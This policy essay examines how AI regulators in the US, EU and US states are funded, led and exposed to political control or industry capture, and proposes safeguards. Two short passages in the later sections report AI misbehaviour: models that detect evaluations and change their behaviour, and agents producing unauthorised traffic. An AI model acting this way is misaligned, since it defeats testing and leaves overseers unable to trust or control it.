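The US AI Safety Institute began in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2024 it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with its British counterpart to test models before release. In June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, President Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

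The 2025 change affected more than the centre's name. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the Commerce Department's complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been "used under the guise of national security". In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the centre. The first was spreading AI use through the American economy, the second was encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, and the fourth was secure deployment.

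The centre still has a safety role. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But it is also the industry's main point of contact in government and has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. If it found a serious flaw in an American model, publishing the result could give a foreign regulator grounds to restrict that model.

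Some supporters of AI oversight welcomed the 2025 change. The president of an advocacy group, quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, took it as a sign the administration understood that innovation and security belong together. He added Congress now had to give the centre enough resources and authority.

Congress has not cut funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That was about 0.5% of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave its parent agency, NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The administration had requested $831.9 million for NIST for 2026, a decrease of about $628 million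 (NIST, 2025), but Congress refused to make that cut.

Both parties now say they want to spend more on the centre. In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish it in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed that it could use more money, particularly to recruit experts whom companies pay far better.

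The centre's leadership has been less stable than its budget. In April 2026 Collin Burns lost the director's job within days of getting it. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The removal may have been a reasonable precaution against the revolving door, since he had recently worked for a company the centre tests. But the administration was also in a legal dispute with Anthropic, so it may have been a way to punish the company. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, although an official told reporters that his appointment had always been temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run the centre since then.

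The best evidence of political control comes from the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think this reporting line could bring the centre more attention and money.

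The Associated Press also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped. The first claim is too broad to describe all the centre's work, because NIST has since announced guidance under the CAISSI name on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The guidance helps developers, but the public cannot learn from it how a particular model performed.

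The change of mission, the removal of Burns and the new reporting line fit political control better than industry capture, because the administration made each change and there is no public evidence that a company asked for them. OpenAI publicly asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but this is only weak evidence against capture. A company might welcome a well-funded federal tester that cannot order it to do anything, especially if the tester's existence weakened the case for a stricter regulator.

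### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so its staff answer to the commissioners. From the start, its job has been both to enforce the AI Act against the developers of general-purpose models and to promote the development and use of AI in Europe.

The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The office can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and can fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is by far the largest gain in authority among the three bodies, but the powers are too new to have a record of use.

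The EU also postponed other parts of the Act in 2026. The duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. National authorities were due to enforce most of these duties, so the delay does little to reduce the office's authority over frontier models. The Commission's original proposal for the delay would have given the office more to supervise, including many systems that developers build on their own models.

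Capture and ordinary administrative failure could both explain the delay. In July 2025 more than forty European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause, which is evidence that industry wanted a delay and acted to get one. But the technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, so a government with no wish to help businesses might have chosen the same dates.

### Regulators cut back before they opened

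California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive developers' safety certifications, issue guidance and charge fees. In July Anthropic wrote to legislators proposing several amendments, including removing the division. An Assembly committee removed it in August, along with the state attorney general's power to sue a developer for careless safety practices before any harm had occurred. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said the amendments addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

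The amended bill kept the division's core functions but gave them to a board within an existing agency, which would update the definition of a covered model and make rules for auditors. It also enlarged that board from five members to nine. The governor vetoed the bill a few weeks later. California's later law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not create a dedicated regulator.

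Of the AI cases, this one has the clearest evidence that a company weakened a regulator. Anthropic asked in writing for the change, and the sponsor acknowledged the company's influence. To call this capture, Carpenter and Moss would also require proof that the change harmed the public. A new division might have spent its first years writing premature rules without enough experts, which was a reasonable argument for using an existing agency. But a board has less capacity than a division with its own staff. The removal therefore comes close to meeting the test for capture on cause, but not on harm.

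Amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed some of its strictest rules but added a regulator. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments followed in 2026, before the law's start date of 1 January 2027.

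| | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Release of an unreasonably risky model | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Dedicated office | None | One within the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules and charge fees |

The amended law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company at that threshold, the maximum first fine fell from $10 million (2% of revenue) to $1 million (0.2%). Either amount is trivial for the largest developers. The new office may matter more in the long run than the change in fines, because it can add to the rules without another legislative vote.

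Hochul faced several pressures to amend the bill. Technology companies lobbied her, and a political group financed by AI investors had promised to oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors. Trump signed an order against state AI laws about a week before she signed the bill. She also had a respectable policy reason, since the amendments brought New York's rules close to California's and spared developers two different systems. There is not enough public evidence to separate these causes and call the result capture.

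### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

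The force's announced aims are to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the interests of all Americans. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the force will also review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures and, within 120 days, recommend what role the federal government should play in oversight.

Clayton argues that the two aims support each other, because a country that is ahead can deal better with the risks, especially those from adversaries. This is plausible for stolen models or smuggled chips, but less convincing when an American model fails a safety test. Holding the model back for three months would protect the public but could shrink the country's lead, and the force would have to choose between the aims, as the Atomic Energy Commission did when it both promoted and regulated reactors. Clayton has already rejected calls for a pause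 in development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

His career does not clearly suggest whether he would be lenient or strict. *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*, a profile in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought 57 cases over digital assets while he was its chairman. He later sat for several years on the board of Apollo, an investment company that has put billions of dollars into AI and digital infrastructure.

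Ferguson's membership is a greater concern for independence. The FTC enforces consumer and competition law against AI companies, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss its chairman at will. Ferguson also belongs to a White House group meant to keep those companies in the lead. He may still bring strong cases against them, but a company that wants to avoid a case can now also argue to the group that it would harm American leadership.

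Prosecutors have a similar arrangement. In November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases and act as its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they open an AI investigation, seek charges or settle, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Coordination can stop two offices from pursuing the same company separately, but it also gives political appointees an early chance to object. Neither body removes anyone's legal powers, so for now their creation makes political control possible but doesn't show that it has happened.

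### Research on industry influence

Three studies have looked for industry influence on AI policy more systematically. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones companies were using.

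| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing what policymakers learn | 9 |
| The industry's status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none, rather than rules that keep competitors out. But most thought that American policy did not yet amount to capture. The interviews are good evidence of what well-placed outsiders noticed, but not of how often an approach succeeded. They took place before all the changes described above except the creation of the bodies. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so it is hard to state the public interest clearly, as the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

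Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a harsher view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common involved making claims about regulation, such as that it stifles innovation, and evading or disputing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy.

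The count shows that such conduct is easy to find in coverage of AI policy, but not that it changed a rule. Articles about a summit or a negotiation are also likely to report the most lobbying, so the rate may be lower at other times. And many people who say that regulation stifles innovation believe it, including politicians who reached that view without being persuaded by a company.

In the third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the narrower question of how people use evidence when American agencies ask for public comments on AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information, removed short and duplicate ones, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence overall. Universities, governments and civil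 society groups cited significantly more research and law.

If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material through public comments, as in Wagner's "information capture", we would expect the opposite pattern. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce such capture. However, they removed attached reports, which might contain much of the technical material, and they compared comments of equal length, which leaves out any advantage from writing more. The study also measures what agencies received, not what persuaded them, and a company that can call a minister or a White House adviser has less need to rely on technical comments.

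None of the three can establish what caused the British delay, the EU's postponement or the changes in New York. Researchers would need records of who asked for each change and what officials had planned before the request.

Oversight can also weaken because models become harder to test, even without pressure from companies or politicians. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, including the British institute and the EU's Act, and notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. Rost made all the ratings alone, and acknowledges that six cases are too few to separate the difficulty of overseeing advanced AI from the poor design of the bodies that oversee it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that an AI agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the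 way, which a tester who checks only the booking will miss. Checking every step takes more time and skill, and the American centre has to do it on the budget it had in 2024.

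## Which protections keep a regulator strong?

The British and American testing centres lack most of the protections that lawmakers have given other regulators, such as their own income or a head politicians cannot easily dismiss. Those protections have drawbacks, so the case for them depends partly on whether independent regulators achieve better results, and the best evidence on that comes from utility regulation.

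### Does independence improve results?

*The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity in Developing Economies* (Cubbin and Stern, 2006) covers 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. It scores each country on four features: whether it had an electricity regulation law, a regulator separate from the ministry, funding from licence fees, and freedom to pay staff more than civil service rates. Countries with higher scores had more generating capacity per person, and the effect kept growing for more than ten years. The study controlled for privatisation and competition, and compared each country with its own past, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain the result.

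*The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) examines the regulated price that new phone companies paid the former monopoly to connect calls in fifteen EU countries from 1997 to 2003. The price was higher where the state owned more of the former monopoly, which suggests that governments used regulation to protect their own investment. The effect was weaker where the regulator had more legal protection from the government.

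In *Independent Agencies, Political Interference, and Firm Investment*, Cambini and Rondi (2017) examined 80 utilities listed on EU stock markets between 1994 and 2004. Firms invested more when an independent regulator oversaw them. Investment also tended to be higher under conservative governments, but not where there was an independent regulator.

Well-governed countries are also more likely to create independent regulators, which makes all three results harder to interpret. Suppose a government reforms its courts and creates an electricity regulator in the same year, and capacity then grows by 10%. If a similar country reforms only its courts and its capacity grows by 7%, the regulator probably explains about 3 percentage points of the growth. Researchers rarely find such a close comparison. Cubbin and Stern allowed for measures of political risk and tested whether growth in capacity had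 led to the reforms, but they could not rule out that some unmeasured change affected their results.

Edwards and Waverman's result is harder to explain by good government alone, because independence mattered most where the state had a financial reason to interfere. The result is also the most relevant to AI, since governments buy AI services and want their own country's developers to succeed. But the three studies measured prices and investment, so they do not show that an independent regulator prevents more accidents.

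### Income outside the annual budget

Independent income protects a regulator from a hostile budget committee, but if that income comes from fees on regulated firms, the firms may gain influence by helping to set the terms. Since 1992, pharmaceutical companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of new drugs. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate targets for the agency's review times.

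In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA's own analysts disputed the data and found no significant link. The fees clearly paid for faster reviews, but it is less clear whether the faster reviews made patients less safe.

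The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, collects fees from listed companies under a 2002 law. These fees did not protect the board from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its budget and appoints its members. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board, but the proposal did not survive in the Senate. The SEC's new chairman then asked the board's chair to resign, and she left in July.

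### A levy on AI investment

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). A levy of 0.02% on that sum would raise

0.0002 × $725 billion = $145 million

A firm that invested $200 billion would pay $40 million. In total, the levy would raise more than fourteen times the American centre's $10 million budget and nearly twice the British institute's budget of roughly $80 million.

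The levy could pay for a serious technical team, but the regulator would have to attract people willing to earn much less than they could in industry. Most US civil servants cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, whereas OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis. If half of the levy paid for technical staff and the rest for computing power and other costs, it would support about 240 people at $300,000 each, including pensions and overheads, or 48 at $1.5 million each. The American centre could afford 16 people at the lower figure and three at the higher one.

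Income from the levy would grow with the industry. If investment rose by 30% a year, the same rate would raise about $414 million after four years, while a fixed budget would stay at $145 million. But if investment halved, so would the regulator's income, even though companies would still be using the models they had already built. The regulator could save part of its income in good years to cover the shortfall.

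The four firms also spend on things other than AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic would pay only indirectly, through the price of the compute they rent. A levy on developers' own spending on AI would be fairer but easier to avoid by relabelling costs. Whichever spending is levied, the law should fix the rate and make the tax authority transfer the money to the regulator automatically. Otherwise a government could appoint a head of the regulator who refuses to request the money, as happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

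### Terms, staff and later jobs

A fixed term helps only if the official can expect to complete it. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared central banks in up to 72 countries. Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made little difference, but inflation was higher where governments often replaced the bank's governor. A long term also keeps a head who is incompetent or close to the industry in office longer. An official limited to a single term has no reappointment to seek, which removes one source of pressure from the government.

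In-house technical staff let a regulator check what firms tell it. Japan's new nuclear regulator absorbed a separate body of technical experts in 2014, addressing one of the weaknesses investigators found after Fukushima. A regulator does not need enough staff to repeat every test, but its staff must be good enough to recognise a faked one. If a private assessor fakes 20 tests and the regulator repeats a randomly chosen 10% of all tests, it has about an 88% chance of repeating at least one fake (1 − 0.9²⁰).

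A cooling-off period stops officials from joining a regulated firm for a year or two after they leave the regulator. It makes favouritism less rewarding, but it also makes the regulator a less attractive employer. An engineer who earns $190,000 and could earn $1.5 million at an AI company would lose about $1.3 million from a one-year ban, even if the regulator kept paying their salary. The evidence on SEC lawyers suggests that a broad ban could also remove a reason for officials to enforce the rules strictly.

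Narrower rules may be a better trade-off for AI because they limit conflicts of interest while letting some experts move between companies and regulators. American law already bars former officials for life from representing someone else to the government on a specific case they worked on. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that private regulators could require staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keep people who recently worked in the industry off their boards, and limit the proportion of staff with industry experience.

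### Contacts, advocates and accident investigators

Rules that make a regulator publish its meetings and messages with companies let competitors and journalists see who asked for what, but only if officials obey the rules. In 2014, the city of San Bruno in California obtained emails between the state's utility regulator and Pacific Gas and Electric, whose gas pipeline had exploded there in 2010, killing eight people. More emails soon showed that the company had privately lobbied officials over which judge would hear one of its cases, despite rules against such contacts. Disclosure rules had not prevented the contacts, but they made it possible to punish the company, which agreed in 2018 to pay $97.5 million in penalties.

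A register of contacts with AI companies would need to cover ministers and White House staff as well as the regulator, because a company may get what it wants from them instead. Publishing every detail immediately could discourage a developer from reporting a security flaw, so the regulator could publish a short summary within days and the details after the developer has fixed the flaw.

A funded public advocate represents households, which cannot easily organise to represent themselves. In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argued that protecting agency heads from dismissal does little to stop industry pressure, and that lawmakers should counter that pressure with other design features, including public advocates. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations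 with the firm, and the same right to prosecute. A firm that won over the regulator would then have to win over the group too. If the group became too friendly with the firm, a rival group could compete for its place.

Public advocates have their best record on utility prices. The economist Stephen Littlechild found that in Florida, settlements negotiated by the state's public advocate produced most of the reductions in electricity rates between 1976 and 2002. A public advocate for AI regulation would have a harder job, because some people care most about catastrophic risks and others about unfair decisions or cheap access to models, and one advocate may not represent them all. The advocate would also need security clearance to see the most sensitive test results.

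A separate accident investigator can criticise the regulator as well as the company, because the investigator approved neither the product nor the rules. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been fully separate from the transport department since 1975. It can demand evidence and publish recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them. The Federal Aviation Administration rejected the NTSB's advice on cargo fires before the ValuJet crash, then acted on it afterwards. Because the advice had been published, the regulator's mistake was easy to prove.

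AI has no equivalent body in the United States. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that neither the export control bureau nor the AI testing centre has authority to make companies report AI incidents. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An investigative body with access to several companies' logs might recognise such a pattern sooner. It would need the power to demand the logs, and companies would want assurance that it would protect their secrets.

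### More than one authority

A company that has captured a national regulator still has to deal with state regulators if both have power over it. American state banks, for example, faced stricter supervision before their state and federal examiners began to take turns. Overlapping authority protects the public only if firms cannot choose one regulator and escape the other. It also raises firms' costs, and conflicting rules can make some products impossible to sell.

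American states have begun to build such an overlap for AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws passed in 2026. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. California will approve independent verification organizations (IVOs) but will not require developers to use them, and Connecticut has a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs. If the federal government stopped enforcing its own rules, the Illinois audits could continue unless Congress passed a law overriding them.

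Treaties and constitutions make a regulator harder to abolish. EU treaties forbid governments from instructing the European Central Bank, and all member states would have to agree to change that. EU law has also protected some national regulators, though slowly. A constitutional guarantee is weaker where one coalition can win enough seats to amend the constitution, as Mexico's experience shows. The same rigidity would be a problem for AI rules. If a treaty defined a frontier model by the compute used to train it, countries might need years to agree on a better definition. A safer treaty would require each country to keep a competent, independent regulator but would leave the technical rules to ordinary law.

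### Who should choose an IVO?

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own IVO. Suppose three IVOs are equally expert, but one reports serious problems in 30% of models and the other two in 10%. Developers have a reason to avoid the strict IVO, which must then become more lenient or lose business. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

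Kalkar and colleagues propose to separate payment from choice:

1. The law requires companies to pay into a common fund, with fees that reflect the size of the company and the difficulty of the evaluation.
2. An oversight body, which need not be part of the government, decides which IVOs are qualified for each type of work.
3. A separately governed fund administrator invites qualified IVOs to submit plans. It compares their prices only after checking their expertise, staff and security.
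4. The administrator assigns the work, by competition or rotation. A developer can object if the IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick a replacement.
5. The administrator pays for completed stages of work, whatever the IVO finds.

Under this system, the strict IVO in the example would get its share of the work even if every developer disliked it. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original IVO could block. IVOs could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate, since an IVO might soften its findings to win a larger consulting contract. A developer could not pass by withholding information, because the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

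The administrator is the weak point, because a government that controlled the appointment could protect a favoured developer by choosing someone who always assigned that developer a lenient IVO. Choosing at random among the qualified IVOs would make this harder. It would sometimes assign a good but less suitable team, which seems acceptable when only a few companies need evaluation and each has a lot at stake. The fund also cannot create evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that most of the bodies in their plan do not yet exist or lack the authority they would need.

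### Competing private regulators

A more ambitious proposal gives private bodies most of the regulator's work. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and any that failed to achieve the required results could lose its licence. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

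They mainly argue that AI changes too quickly for civil servants to invent the tools to regulate it. A company that could sell those tools to many developers would attract investors and engineers. Governments would also have fewer bodies to watch, perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Each regulator would have a reason to report competitors that cheated. A private regulator licensed in several countries could save developers from separate inspections in each, while every government kept its own standards.

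Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that met a private regulator's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball, who was then a fellow at Fathom, argues that a single government regulator would attract lobbying from lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens, as well as from AI companies. He also doubts that Congress would fund it properly.

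Private regulators may be easier to capture than public ones because they depend on the companies they regulate for business. Ball proposes countering this with collective punishment. If the government revoked a private regulator's licence for negligence, every company it covered would lose its protection from lawsuits, so careful companies should avoid a lax regulator.

Whether this works depends on how likely the government is to act. Suppose a lax regulator saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost it $500 million. If there is a 1% chance each year that the government revokes the licence, the expected cost is $5 million a year, so the developer still saves money by staying with the lax regulator. At 3%, the expected cost is $15 million, and the developer would do better to switch. But the threat becomes less believable as a lax regulator covers more large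 companies, because a government may hesitate to punish several leading developers for one company's failure, particularly if it relies on their models.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to examine how governments should pay private regulators. In its model, a private regulator first decides whether to invest in good testing, and AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to be safe. Some companies are always safe and some are always reckless, but the important ones are safe only if their regulator has good tests.

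Suppose good testing costs the regulator 1, and the government pays it a reward of 2 only when it catches unsafe behaviour. If the regulator tests well, the companies behave safely, so it catches nothing and loses 1. If it tests poorly, it also catches nothing but spends nothing. The regulator therefore does better by saving the money, and the companies become reckless.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend paying every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. A regulator with good tests then earns 2 and spends 1, for a profit of 1. One with poor tests loses the reward because the companies it oversees are reckless. But if the government never discovers what the regulator missed, the one with poor tests keeps the full 2 and makes more profit than the one with good tests.

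A market of private regulators therefore still needs a skilled public regulator to check it. Hadfield and Clark accept this, and cite the rating agencies and Boeing as cases where governments relied on private checks without overseeing them properly. They also concede that competition may fail where only two or three companies build a type of AI, which is close to the case for frontier models. Bova and colleagues' model, by contrast, has 50 AI companies and 50 regulators. Private regulators look more promising for the many businesses that use AI in cars, banking or medicine than for the few that build frontier models.

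### What remains available in the United States?

*Trump v. Slaughter* removed the legal basis for protecting the heads of most federal regulators from dismissal, but Congress can still use other protections. The table gives the likely legal position for an AI regulator. Parts of it are inferred, because no court has yet ruled on one.

| Protection | Available? | How a president could still weaken it |
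|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms for the head | In name only | Dismiss the head |
| A levy set in law | Yes | Appoint a head who does not spend the money |
| Skilled staff on higher pay | Yes | Leave posts empty or make staff easier to dismiss |
| Published contacts and decisions | Yes | Move the discussions to an office the rule does not cover |
| An investigator that reports to Congress | Yes, probably with removal protection | Withhold executive records |
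| State regulators | Yes, unless Congress overrides them | Sue the states or press Congress to act |
| Lawsuits by states and injured people | Yes, within limits set by the courts | Support a law that grants companies immunity |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, is a better model for an AI investigator than the National Transportation Safety Board. The GAO's head serves a single fifteen-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. An investigator built this way could examine incidents and publish its findings, but it could not fine a developer or stop a model.

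The wording of duties matters more now that the president can fire the regulator's head at will. If a law says the regulator "may" audit developers, a new head can stop the audits, but if it says the regulator "must" publish an audit of every frontier developer each year, a court can order the regulator to publish them. Congress should also be careful about letting officials decide which companies the law covers. Mehta describes how American officials in 2023 tightened the rules for designating financial firms as important to the whole system, then proposed in 2026 to reverse part of the change.

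A common fund for IVOs would have the same problem as a regulator. If its administrator could collect compulsory fees and decide who evaluates a developer, courts might regard this as executive power, and the president could then dismiss the administrator. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the fees and the random assignment of IVOs to developers into law, so that a new administrator would have few decisions to change.

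### A regulator with too much protection

An AI regulator that nobody could influence would also be dangerous. It would know every developer's secrets and might be able to delay a model worth billions of dollars. It could use that power to punish a critic, keep out newcomers, or suppress lawful uses of AI that its officials disliked. Even sincere staff might all make the same mistake. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and AI company employees often share social circles and hold similar views about risk, which could produce a "monoculture".

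J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 until his death in 1972, and kept damaging information about politicians and activists. He had no fixed term and presidents could dismiss him, but his files and reputation made this politically risky. In 1976 Congress limited later directors to a single ten-year term. An AI regulator could gain similar influence if it kept confidential records of what people did with AI models. It should therefore collect information about models and developers, but not about individual users unless an investigation requires it.

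Limits on a regulator's power can protect the public without giving politicians control over each decision. The law could require a regulator to give written reasons, let a developer appeal to a court within days, and drop an emergency order after a few weeks unless a judge extended it. The staff who test a model could be separate from those who decide on a penalty. However, a developer with good lawyers could use these limits to delay urgent action.

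Since 1967, Canada's finance minister has been able to overrule the central bank in a serious disagreement, but only through a specific written instruction that the minister must publish. No minister has ever used the power. A similar rule for AI would let a government stop a regulator that was abusing its position, and voters would know who had made the decision. The rule would fail if ministers could get the same result by asking privately, so the regulator would also have to publish any informal request to change a decision.
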